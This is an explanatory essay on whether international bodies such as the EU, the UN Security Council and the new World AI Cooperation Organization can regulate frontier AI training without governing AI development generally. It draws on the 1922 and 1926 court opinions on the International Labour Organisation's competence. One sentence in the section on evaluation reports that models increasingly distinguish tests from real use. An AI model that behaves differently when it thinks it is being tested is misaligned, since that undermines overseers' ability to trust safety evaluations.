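# The Power of International Bodies to Regulate Frontier AI Training Without Governing AI Development Generally

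## What determines an international body's powers, and what does AI training consist of?

States create an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO) by signing a treaty, and the body has only the powers that treaty gives it. Lawyers call these powers its competence, which covers the subjects it may deal with and the kinds of action it may take on them. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for international AI bodies, from expert panels to agencies that would enforce restrictions. The stricter proposals raise the question of how to limit such a body's powers. States might want it to keep frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from causing a catastrophe, but not to decide how AI develops. It is not obvious that a treaty can grant the first power without the second.

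Suppose that states set up a body with a one-sentence mandate to prevent AI disasters. It learns something alarming about a half-trained model and orders the developer's government to stop the training run, which is the computation that produces a model or further adjusts it. The order regulates safety, because that is its purpose, but it also regulates production, because a company has to stop making its product, perhaps after spending a great deal of money. Both descriptions are accurate, so choosing between them cannot settle whether the body had the power to give the order. Judges faced much the same problem in 1922, in a dispute about a labour organisation's powers over farming, and had to look for the answer in the treaty.

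*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would allow such an order. The draft was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under Article IV, a "Coalition Technical Body" monitors large training runs. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it thinks the run is safe to continue. Because the treaty grants this power expressly, there is little doubt about the body's competence to use it. The imagined body has no such article and would have to derive the power from its purpose, which is a weaker legal basis than it seems.

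### Where the powers come from

A state can regulate AI, or any other subject, without an international grant of power, although international law and its own constitution restrict how it does so. Lawyers call this general competence. States create an international body for a particular job, to which they consent, and its officials must be able to point to a power before they use it. They are like an agent with a power of attorney to sell a house, who cannot use it to sell the car.

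Under the principle of conferral, an international body has only the powers its member states have given it. The principle of speciality expresses the same idea in terms of the body's purpose. The International Court of Justice explained in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* that states give an organisation powers whose limits depend on the common interests they have entrusted to it. A body created for AI safety would therefore have no authority, on that basis alone, over AI's effect on wages.

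Treaties are never complete, though, and the law allows for implied powers, which are unwritten but required by the body's stated functions. *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* stresses that these powers always derive from the founding treaty and supplement the powers in it. A body whose function is to inspect training runs can very plausibly claim an implied power to hire inspectors and to keep what they learn confidential, but an implied power to stop a run is a much larger claim.

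An act beyond a body's legal powers is ultra vires. Bernsdorff observes in *Actos y decisiones que exceden las competencias de una organización internacional* that international judges have considered whether such acts are valid without arriving at a general principle for deciding. Because of this uncertainty, a government that dislikes a stop order can call it ultra vires and let its developer continue training. The training run may well end before the legal dispute is resolved.

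### The ladder of powers

An international body's powers differ in force as well as in subject. The weakest is the power to study a matter and report on it. Stronger powers, in ascending order, are to make recommendations, to set standards that states may decline, to bind states, and to act directly on companies. The *1946 Constitution of the World Health Organization*, the founding treaty of the UN's health agency, includes nearly all of these powers.

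The WHO may conduct research and report on many health questions, and its assembly may make recommendations on any matter within its competence. The assembly may also adopt regulations on five listed subjects, including quarantine and the safety of medicines in international trade. After due notice, these take effect for every member except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. The assembly may adopt conventions on anything within its competence by a two-thirds vote, but a convention binds only the members that accept it. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a regulation but not by a convention.

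In aviation, a state whose rules differ from a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) must notify ICAO immediately, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. States have no such duty for differences from "recommended practices". ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of state authorities. An airline answers to its national regulator, whose rules may differ from the international standard.

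International bodies ordinarily bind states, and states bind companies. The main prohibition in the draft by Scher and colleagues follows this pattern by having each state promise not to conduct oversized training runs or let anyone within its jurisdiction conduct them. A stop order issued this way goes through a ministry, which needs a domestic law that lets it shut down a computation in a private building. Without such a law, the international power is legally valid but slow to take effect.

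International bodies rarely have direct power over companies, and the European Union is the best-known exception. The draft treaty comes close to granting such power in one provision, which requires inspectors to be physically present at the facility and approve a large training run in writing before it starts. They may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors formally represent the United States and China, not the new body, though this distinction may matter little to the developer.

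The WHO's constitution also shows why the subjects a body can address and the powers it has over each are separate questions. Hospital services are within the WHO's competence, since its functions include studying and reporting on them, but they are not among the five subjects on which it can adopt regulations. The assembly can therefore recommend a way of running hospitals, or offer states a convention about it, but it cannot adopt a hospital regulation that binds every member that fails to object. Similarly, a treaty might put frontier training within a body's mandate and still give it no power to order anything.

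The current political proposal covers frontier AI but does not include a power to stop a training run. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 political leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call demands that companies submit to mandatory testing before deployment, but does not list this as a power of the institution. It also does not create the institution yet. The *Hindustan Times* article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that neither the United States nor China was among the signatories at its launch.

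### Making a frontier model

Whether a rule on AI training affects only training depends on which part of the process it regulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a process with several stages that requires computing power, data and specialised labour. It estimates that acquiring these to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

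Training starts with hardware. A developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips and links them together in data centres. A rule on compute can apply before training begins, by tracking chips from the factory or by forbidding large clusters outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues propose both, because the chips are expensive and their supply chain is concentrated. But the same chips also run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. Much of the activity inspectors see will therefore be ordinary commercial use, and their first task is to work out whether a given machine is training a model or serving one.

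Training also uses very large collections of data, which may be text, images, audio or computer code, some of it produced by other models. A rule might exclude certain material (most obviously, instructions for making pathogens), require the developer to disclose what data it used, or give an inspector the right to examine the data. The draft treaty adopts the fullest form of inspection, requiring a state to report a large run in advance, with all the training code and data, and to give the body's staff supervised access.

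In pre-training, the model first learns general patterns from those data. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. It processes an example, then an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats across the dataset. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies; the draft's outright ban begins at 10^24 FLOP. The threshold uses compute as a measurable proxy for what a trained system can do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit those capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training.

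Post-training is further training of a model after pre-training. The developer might train the model on selected examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the weights change again, post-training also counts as a training run under the draft's definition, and the draft sets a separate, lower limit for it.

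What happens after initial training matters to a drafter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more initial training, but recent ones have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Because that extra computation changes no weights, it is not training under the draft's definition. A body with authority only over training could not regulate it, however much it added to what the model could do.

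Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers can test intermediate versions during a training run as well as the finished model. A rule could specify the tests, who performs them, how much access the testers get and what consequences follow from the results. The consequences are the delicate part because somebody has to judge which results are bad enough to trigger them. The pause order in the draft treaty depends on such a judgement, and the evidence for that judgement may be poor. The same report warns that results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more often distinguish tests from actual use.

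The last stage is release, when the company offers the model through its own servers or publishes the weights, which it cannot recall once they are published. A rule on training would ordinarily not cover this stage. But if a rule on testing makes passing an evaluation a condition of release, it also regulates access to the market.

### Training and AI development

Much of what people mean by AI development falls outside that sequence, including research on better algorithms, the small models that a university or start-up can train cheaply, the applications that hospitals and banks build on existing models, and industrial policy, such as subsidies or the choice of where data centres go. Regulating training means setting conditions on certain large computations, on what goes into them, or on the testing of what comes out. Governing AI development would mean deciding who may build AI, for what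 uses and how fast, and which research goes ahead.

Campaigners rely on this difference. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an international ban on superintelligence, AI that could outcompete humanity and escape its control, "is not about AI in general". The draft bill from his organisation, ControlAI, would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. This purpose is clear and narrow, but a treaty has to confer the powers needed to achieve it, and those may be wide.

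The draft by Scher and colleagues has an equally narrow target, but it also restricts research into AI algorithms. It does so because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which weakens a fixed compute limit year by year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same regime, combines the limit on training with tracking of chip production and limits on research that would undermine that limit, including research that increases general-purpose capabilities. It would leave people free to run existing systems, but it would consolidate and monitor even small clusters if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model.

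Some of this widening is less visible. Under the draft treaty, large runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so whoever keeps the list influences how engineers build AI. The technical body may also grant exemptions from the general ban for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exemptions are partly a form of restraint, though they also let the body choose which industries get large models. However, the draft leaves every run below its lower threshold free of approval and oversight, a limit that a court could apply.

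An incidental effect of a power is different from an additional power. An incidental effect falls on a subject outside the body's mandate but results from using a power inside it. For example, if a limit on training runs slows the whole industry down, the body has not thereby claimed authority over industrial growth. A ban on algorithm research, however, is a separate rule on a separate subject. The body needs a power to impose it, either stated in the text or implied, even if the limit on training would fail without the ban.

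The pause order can be a safety measure or a way of governing AI development generally, depending on its scope. When the body halts one run because of what monitors found in that model, it takes a safety measure that burdens one company. The draft treaty also lets the body pause a whole "class of training runs" until it judges that training may safely go on. If that class is every frontier run in the world, the body is using the same subparagraph to set the pace of AI development.

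## Which international bodies have power over AI training today?

No existing international body has an express power to pause a training run. The European Union can fine developers and keep their models off its market. The UN Security Council could order all states to control training if no permanent member vetoed the order. The remaining bodies study AI, discuss it or coordinate national policies, and most exclude military uses.

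### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly to the companies that make frontier models. Its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely among its members. A second basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports a few rules on biometric systems. The EU can use Article 114 to make products safer, but only through rules that help its single market work. The EU's Court of Justice applied this limit in 2000 when it annulled a directive against tobacco advertising. Banning advertisements on items such as parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between members, and the court held that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market.

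Because of this basis in trade, the Act covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. A company that trains a model in California and sells access to it in Spain is covered, for example. These developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

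The Act has wide exclusions. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release, or to models built solely for scientific research. It also leaves national security to the member states and excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The exclusion for work before release, read literally, would exempt nearly all training. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads it more narrowly. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, so a developer has to consider serious risks from then on. The Act partly supports this reading, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it may well learn this before the run ends. The Commission's reading is weakest for a model that the developer keeps for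 its own use. The Act's preamble suggests that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and the duties in the articles depend on the model reaching the market.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to the source code if necessary) and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought mainly to postpone duties for "high-risk"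 AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The proposal kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models and would have extended the AI Office's supervision to applications that a developer builds on its own model.

None of these powers lets the Commission stop a training run. The Commission could warn a developer midway through a run that the finished model could not be sold in Europe, and many companies would change their plans. But a company willing to lose its European customers could continue training. The EU therefore has no express power over training but regulates it by setting conditions for access to a market that developers want. The EU is also involved in AI development more broadly, since it funds AI research and supports the AI industry under other articles of its treaties.

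### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has no mandate specific to AI, but it does not need one to act on AI training. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it determines what counts as a threat to the peace, and under Chapter VII it can then order measures that all UN members must carry out. These powers apply whatever technology causes the threat. If the Council found that a training run in one country endangered the others, it could very plausibly order that country to stop the run.

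The UN Security Council could also make a general rule, as it did in Resolution 1540 of 2004. The Council was worried that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and existing treaties dealt mostly with states. It ordered every state to deny support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts in domestic law, and to control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection and export checks. States report their measures to a committee of the Council, which cannot inspect laboratories or prosecute anyone.

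A resolution on AI could work the same way. It might order every state to license large training runs and track advanced chips, and leave each national regulator to deal with the companies. But the wording of Resolution 1540 would not suit AI well, because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, and a frontier developer normally trains its models lawfully at home. To reach such a company, the Council would have to tell governments which runs they may not permit, which would come much closer to writing AI regulation for the world. Some states, including Pakistan, already objected in 2004 that the Council was legislating for countries that had no vote on the matter.

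Resolution 1540 also has a limiting clause, which leaves unchanged states' rights and duties under the main weapons treaties and the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the chemical weapons inspectorate. The Council could write a similar clause to protect AI research or the training of small models, because its power to make a rule includes the power to make a narrower one.

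The main obstacle to a binding Security Council rule on AI training is the vote. A decision needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it, though not by abstaining. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, can therefore each block such a rule. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). A permanent member can also veto the repeal of a rule that has no end date, even if every other member wants to repeal it. A government that feared a permanent authority over AI would therefore want an expiry date in the text.

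The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI in September 2026, and they are setting up an AI hotline, according to a headline in Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. A hotline would let one government warn the other about an alarming training run, but it would not oblige the other to act. Talks between two governments also do not in themselves create a body with powers of its own.

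### The Council of Europe convention

States outside Europe can also join the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. Parties to the treaty promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each does so through its own legislation. For private companies, a party may apply the convention's duties or choose other suitable measures. The parties meet in a conference that can discuss the treaty and make recommendations but cannot give orders to a developer.

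Training falls mostly outside the convention. As the newsletter article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains, the convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It could therefore cover a trial of an unreleased model on real applicants for welfare benefits. It probably would not cover a training run on isolated computers, even if the finished model would be very dangerous, because the exception depends on the effects of testing and not on what might happen later. The convention also excludes national defence and allows exceptions for national security.

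The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras, a professor of international law, wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has a much broader subject. China proposed it, and 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it. By November it had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most of south-east Asia, but not the United States.

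Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 lists the organisation's purposes, which are to make AI available to all, to expand cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal with its risks together. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching supply and demand for AI among the members
- cooperating on capacity building, which means helping states acquire skills and infrastructure
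- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint work on science and technology, including open-source AI
- promoting global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

WAICO's members have included AI development strategies in its mandate, which a narrow safety body would disclaim. But its functions are to match, coordinate and promote, and none of them gives it the power to license, inspect or stop a training run. Under the principle of conferral, the breadth of its subject cannot give it that power either. Its founders also play down any such ambition. Sun and Zhou (2026) describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development, in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Russia's digital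 ministry gave a similar account in Kommersant's *Нейросетям подписали глобальное развитие*, saying that the agreement does not regulate technology transfer or oblige members to use particular models, and that cooperation remains voluntary and subject to national law.

The ministry mentioned one activity that comes close to regulating training, which is developing common ways to assess how safe and effective AI systems are. If many members adopted the same tests, developers who wanted their business would have to take them into account. But each member would make the tests compulsory through its own law, and WAICO would only have helped write them.

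Magliveras sees more potential in WAICO and suggests that it could produce binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. This power is hard to find in the functions he lists, because coordinating governance rules means bringing the members' own rules closer together, not enacting rules for them. A later reader of the agreement could perhaps argue that promoting "safe" AI requires something firmer, but would have to overcome the founders' repeated assurances that cooperation is voluntary.

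WAICO's voting rules do not make its decisions on training binding either. Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. With 38 members the quorum is 26, so if all 26 voted, 18 states could adopt a recommendation on training over the objections of the other eight. The recommendation would still not be binding, and a member that disliked WAICO's direction could leave on a year's notice.

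The agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, according to its decision in Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The date is right only if a third state had also ratified in time.

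### The UN's panel, dialogue and agencies

Apart from the Security Council, the UN deals with AI mainly through study and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess existing research and report on it without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views, first held in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI.

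The panel can study training. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Such a brief might persuade a government to halt a training run, but the panel can only advise, and Magliveras doubts that either body can lead to binding law.

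The UN's two bodies and WAICO exclude military AI, and the EU largely does too. This exclusion makes training difficult to regulate because, while a missile is built for military use, a single training run can produce a general-purpose model that both hospitals and armies use. If a body may regulate only civilian training, a government can remove a run from its authority by calling it military. A body allowed to examine only runs with no possible military use could not examine any frontier training, because every frontier model has a possible military use.

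On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. He wants it within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. According to the Berliner Zeitung, the framework would bring together safety tests, standards and transparency, with independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents, and would aim for national approaches that are compatible rather than identical. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, as HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported. It would help countries build their own safety institutions.

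The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that its member states created to deal with telecommunications. When they adopted their first general resolution on AI in 2022, they tied it to telecommunications and information technology. The ITU can plausibly write standards for AI in a phone network, or for describing and exchanging data. Although training uses networks to connect thousands of chips, a rule on how capable a model may become would have very little to do with telecommunications. The ITU's technical standards are also voluntary until a state writes them into its law.

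### Two proposals for a new body

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders launched in September, now has the support of 32 states and the European Commission, according to Gill in HeadTopics. The institution it proposes would have a narrower remit than WAICO and perhaps greater powers. It would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a modest power because the states would then decide what to do. The Call also proposes that the institution "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors to a data centre or developing methods for national inspectors to use. The choice, which the Call leaves to the negotiators, would make a great difference to developers.

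The Call's organisers chose not to ask for a halt or a slowdown in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would personally like a new UN institution similar to the IAEA, but he has left its form open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN. If a treaty grew out of the Call and did not mention pauses either, its history would make it harder to argue that the institution it created had an implied power to order them.

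The Call has broader aims than its title suggests. The text from the office of the President of the Republic of Finland asks that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and that all regions have scientific capacity and expertise. Poorer countries could reasonably ask for these things in return for their support. But if the drafters included them in the new institution's purposes, its mandate would cover AI development as well as safety, and the principle of speciality would no longer confine it to safety.

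Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposed a standards body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering. The G7 governments created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Its members examine one another's laws and how well they work, and it publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere are more careful with customers from those countries, which makes it more expensive to do business there, and governments often change their laws to get off the list.

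Trager and colleagues had already described how this might work for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their proposed organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. Other states could ban imports of goods made using AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country specialised chips. French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested something similar for the Paris Call for AI Security, a separate statement by governments and AI companies. In a message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles, dpa-AFX reported.

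This approach avoids much of the legal problem of competence. A body without a founding treaty has no treaty powers to exceed, and a developer takes orders only from its own government. However, the penalties can hurt uninvolved companies. If a country failed to supervise two or three very large training runs, an import ban could also hurt its makers of medical software. The body can also expand beyond its original subject more easily without a treaty. The FATF started with drug money, extended its recommendations to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, and took on terrorist financing in 2001 and later the financing of weapons proliferation. Its members could agree to each extension among themselves, without amending a treaty or asking parliaments for ratification.

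## What did the 1922 rulings say when a labour mandate touched production?

The 1922 rulings allowed the International Labour Organisation (ILO) to propose rules on how farms treat their workers, but not to study or promote better ways of farming. States created the ILO in 1919, in Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, to improve working conditions. The treaty did not task it with raising output. But almost any rule about workers changes what their employer can produce, so the judges had to decide how far into production a labour mandate could go.

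The ILO had little power over its member states. Each state sent two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's conference, which could adopt a recommendation or a draft convention by a two-thirds majority. Each government then had to submit the text to its legislature or another competent authority. If this led to no action, the government had no further obligation, so an ILO vote could not shorten the working day on French farms unless France agreed.

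### France's objection

The ILO's first conference voted 42 to 14 in 1919 to take up farm labour at a later meeting, according to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922). The agenda for 1921 therefore included farm workers' hours, unemployment, housing, right to form unions and protection against accidents. Switzerland asked the ILO to drop or postpone these items but did not pursue the request. In May 1921 France argued only that it was the wrong time to discuss hours on farms. In October, less than three weeks before the conference voted, France also made a legal argument that the treaty did not specifically mention agricultural workers, so the ILO should postpone all the farming items until someone had settled whether it was competent to deal with them.

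The conference rejected the legal objection by 74 votes to 20, but France got part of what it wanted when the conference dropped working hours from the agenda. An item that a government had opposed needed two-thirds of the votes to stay, and the item on hours got 63 votes to 39, five short. The other items stayed on the agenda, and the conference adopted three draft conventions and seven recommendations on farm workers. It also voted to bring hours back at its next meeting.

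France then went to the Council of the League of Nations, which could ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, for an advisory opinion. In January 1922 the French representative proposed asking whether the ILO was competent in agricultural labour and, if so, how far its powers extended. The Council referred only the first question. In May, Drummond (1922), the League's Secretary-General, asked the Court whether the ILO's competence extended to "international regulation of the conditions of labour of persons employed in agriculture".

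France wrote again in June to request another question. On 18 July the League of Nations (1922) asked the Court whether the ILO could also examine proposals for "the organisation and development of methods of agricultural production", and other questions like it. The Council had first heard Albert Thomas, the ILO's director, and René Viviani for France. A cable in the Star (Christchurch), *League of Nations* (1922), described the French point as concerning matters such as the eight-hour day in agriculture. That was probably what worried French farmers, but working hours belonged to the first question, while the new one concerned farming methods.

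### Labour conditions on farms

Much of the argument on the first question concerned one French adjective. Some clauses in the French text of the treaty used *industrielle*, which in ordinary French suggests factories, and opponents of the ILO's competence wanted to read all of Part XIII in that sense. The minutes in the Permanent Court of International Justice's *First Ordinary Session* (1922) show the Court's president, Loder, referring the British representative to the Oxford dictionary's entries on "industry" and "industrial", because their meaning might greatly influence the answer. The judges later also consulted Littré's French dictionary. They found that in both languages the words could include or exclude farming, and that the meaning depended on context.

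The context favoured a wide meaning. The Court pointed out that the preamble, which sets out the ILO's purposes, refers to "conditions of labour" and never uses the disputed adjective. The preamble also justifies international action on the ground that a country with poor working conditions makes it harder for others to improve theirs. The judges attributed this to competition in world markets, and thought the reasoning applied to farming to some extent. They said that agriculture employed more than half of the world's wage-earners, and did not believe that a general labour organisation would leave out so many people because the treaty had not named them. The arguments against including farms would also have excluded shipping and fishing, yet nobody had questioned the ILO's competence when it spent nearly all of its 1920 conference on seamen.

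Opponents also argued that states had given up some of their sovereign rights by creating the ILO, so its competence should not be extended by interpretation. The Court conceded that there might be "some force in this argument", but said that the question in every case was what the treaty actually meant. It would read the treaty as a whole, without relying on phrases taken out of context. Under this approach, a narrow grant of power remains narrow, but a government cannot shrink a broad one just by pointing out that it limits sovereignty.

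The judges could more easily take a relaxed view of sovereignty in 1922 because the ILO could only make proposals. When opponents objected that an eight-hour day and a weekly day of rest did not suit farms, the judges replied that no measure could apply in a country that did not see fit to adopt it. They did not say that their broad reading of the treaty depended on this, but judges interpreting a treaty that let an international body halt a training run could not offer the same reassurance. A government might reasonably ask them to require clearer wording in the treaty.

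On 12 August 1922 the Court answered yes to the first question. Two of its members, Weiss and Negulesco, declared that they could not concur.

### Production in itself

The second question was odd because the ILO agreed with France. Its director, Thomas, declared "categorically" in a memorandum to the Court that organising and developing agricultural production was outside the ILO's competence, and he repeated this at the hearing. The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922) records that France still wanted an authoritative ruling. France's caution makes sense, since a later director or conference could disagree with Thomas.

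The judges reached the same conclusion as the disclaimer without relying on it. They said the answer had to come from the treaty, because the ILO derived its existence and powers from the treaty alone. An organisation's own account of its limits is therefore weaker evidence than a limit that states have written into its founding treaty.

The judges first considered an industry other than farming, one that makes cloth. The ILO could promote any measure to benefit the people who worked in it. But if the ILO claimed a right to consider improvements in manufacturing, in order to make more or better cloth, that would be "a totally different matter". The judges then applied the same reasoning to farms. The two opinions of 12 August are consistent because the ILO's mandate covered the workers in every industry but not what they produced.

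The treaty's list of purposes supported this. It included hours, wages, the prevention of unemployment, protection from disease and injury, pensions and vocational training, and it ended with "other measures". The Court read that phrase in light of the rest of the list, as meaning other measures to improve the conditions of labour and relieve hardship, though the phrase alone might have covered production.

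The judges observed that shorter hours might reduce or increase output, and that vocational training would obviously tend to increase it. The ILO could adopt a rule despite such effects, but it did not have to ignore them. If a measure would cause a material fall in production, the ILO could properly consider this before deciding whether to adopt it.

The ILO could also examine how people made things. The Court's examples were white phosphorus and white lead. Matchmakers who worked with white phosphorus could develop a disease that destroyed the jaw, and white lead, a paint pigment, poisoned painters. A rule against either substance interferes directly with a method of production, but it is still a labour rule because the method makes the workers ill.

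The mandate did not cover the organisation and development of production "from the economic points of view". The ILO could not consider production "in itself", apart from the specific points on which the treaty gave it powers. For example, it could investigate whether white lead harmed painters, but not whether some other pigment would cover more wall for the same money.

The judges described the effects of the ILO's work on production as "only incidental", meaning that they arose from the ILO's proper work, whatever their size. A farmer limited to an eight-hour day at harvest time might lose a good part of his crop, and the Court plainly had such losses in mind when it mentioned a material fall in production.

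The League had also asked about "other questions of a like character", but the judges declined to say what these might be. They did not consider a rule that directly limited how much an industry could produce, since nobody had suggested that the ILO might adopt one.

### The baker who works at night

Four years later the Court considered a rule that did more than affect an outside subject. The ILO's conference had drafted a convention banning "proprietors as well as workers" from baking bread and pastry at night. Britain proposed an amendment to exempt employers and self-employed people. The conference rejected it by 73 votes to 36 and adopted the convention in June 1925 by 81 votes to 26. The employers' delegates still doubted that an organisation for protecting employees had the power to regulate when a master baker could bake.

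The employers first wanted to ask the Permanent Court of International Justice whether the ILO could regulate employers' own work at all, but the ILO's Governing Body narrowed the question. In *Competence of the International Labour Organization to Regulate, Incidentally, the Personal Work* (1926), also known as Advisory Opinion No. 13, the judges therefore had to decide only whether the ILO could regulate such work incidentally, when the employer did the same work as his employees and the purpose was to protect the employees. They assumed that an employer's own work was normally outside the ILO's competence.

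The Court said yes, mainly because the protection might otherwise fail. States had given the ILO a broad power to help them secure humane conditions of labour, and the judges found it inconceivable that those states had meant to stop it from proposing measures essential to doing so. The judges deliberately did not examine conditions in the baking trade. But if owners may bake at night and their employees may not, an inspector who sees a lit oven at three in the morning has to establish who is using it, and a bakery that obeys the rule may lose customers to the family shop next door.

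The judges found support in existing practice. Laws that closed shops and factories at certain hours, or on Sundays, already stopped the owner's work along with the employees'. An international convention of 1906 had banned the manufacture, import and sale of matches containing white phosphorus, and the states that wrote the Treaty of Versailles had put the extension of that ban on the agenda of the ILO's first conference. The ILO had since proposed a convention restricting white lead in painting, which at least eleven governments had ratified. Nobody had told the Court of any objection that this convention exceeded the ILO's competence.

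Opinion No. 13, given in 1926, goes further than the 1922 opinions. The judges had already accepted that a rule for workers could affect production, and they now accepted a rule that itself applied to the employer, who was outside the mandate. They thought that "no sharp line" could in practice separate an incidental effect from incidental regulation, and that it mattered little whether the text mentioned the employer. They looked instead at whether regulating his work was the main purpose of the measure or a supporting part of it.

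The Court's 1922 and 1926 statements about motive fit together a little awkwardly. In 1922 it had distinguished studying a process "with the view of" increasing output from studying it to protect workers. In 1926, when the two sides disagreed about why states had banned white phosphorus in matches, the judges said that they had to look at a measure's practical effect rather than its supposed predominant motive. The two statements are compatible if the purpose that counts is the one a measure visibly serves, not what the delegates privately wanted. On that reading, a body could not bring an industrial policy within a safety mandate by calling it a safety measure, and a developer could not defeat a genuine safety rule by showing that some of the governments that voted for it hoped to hold back a competitor.

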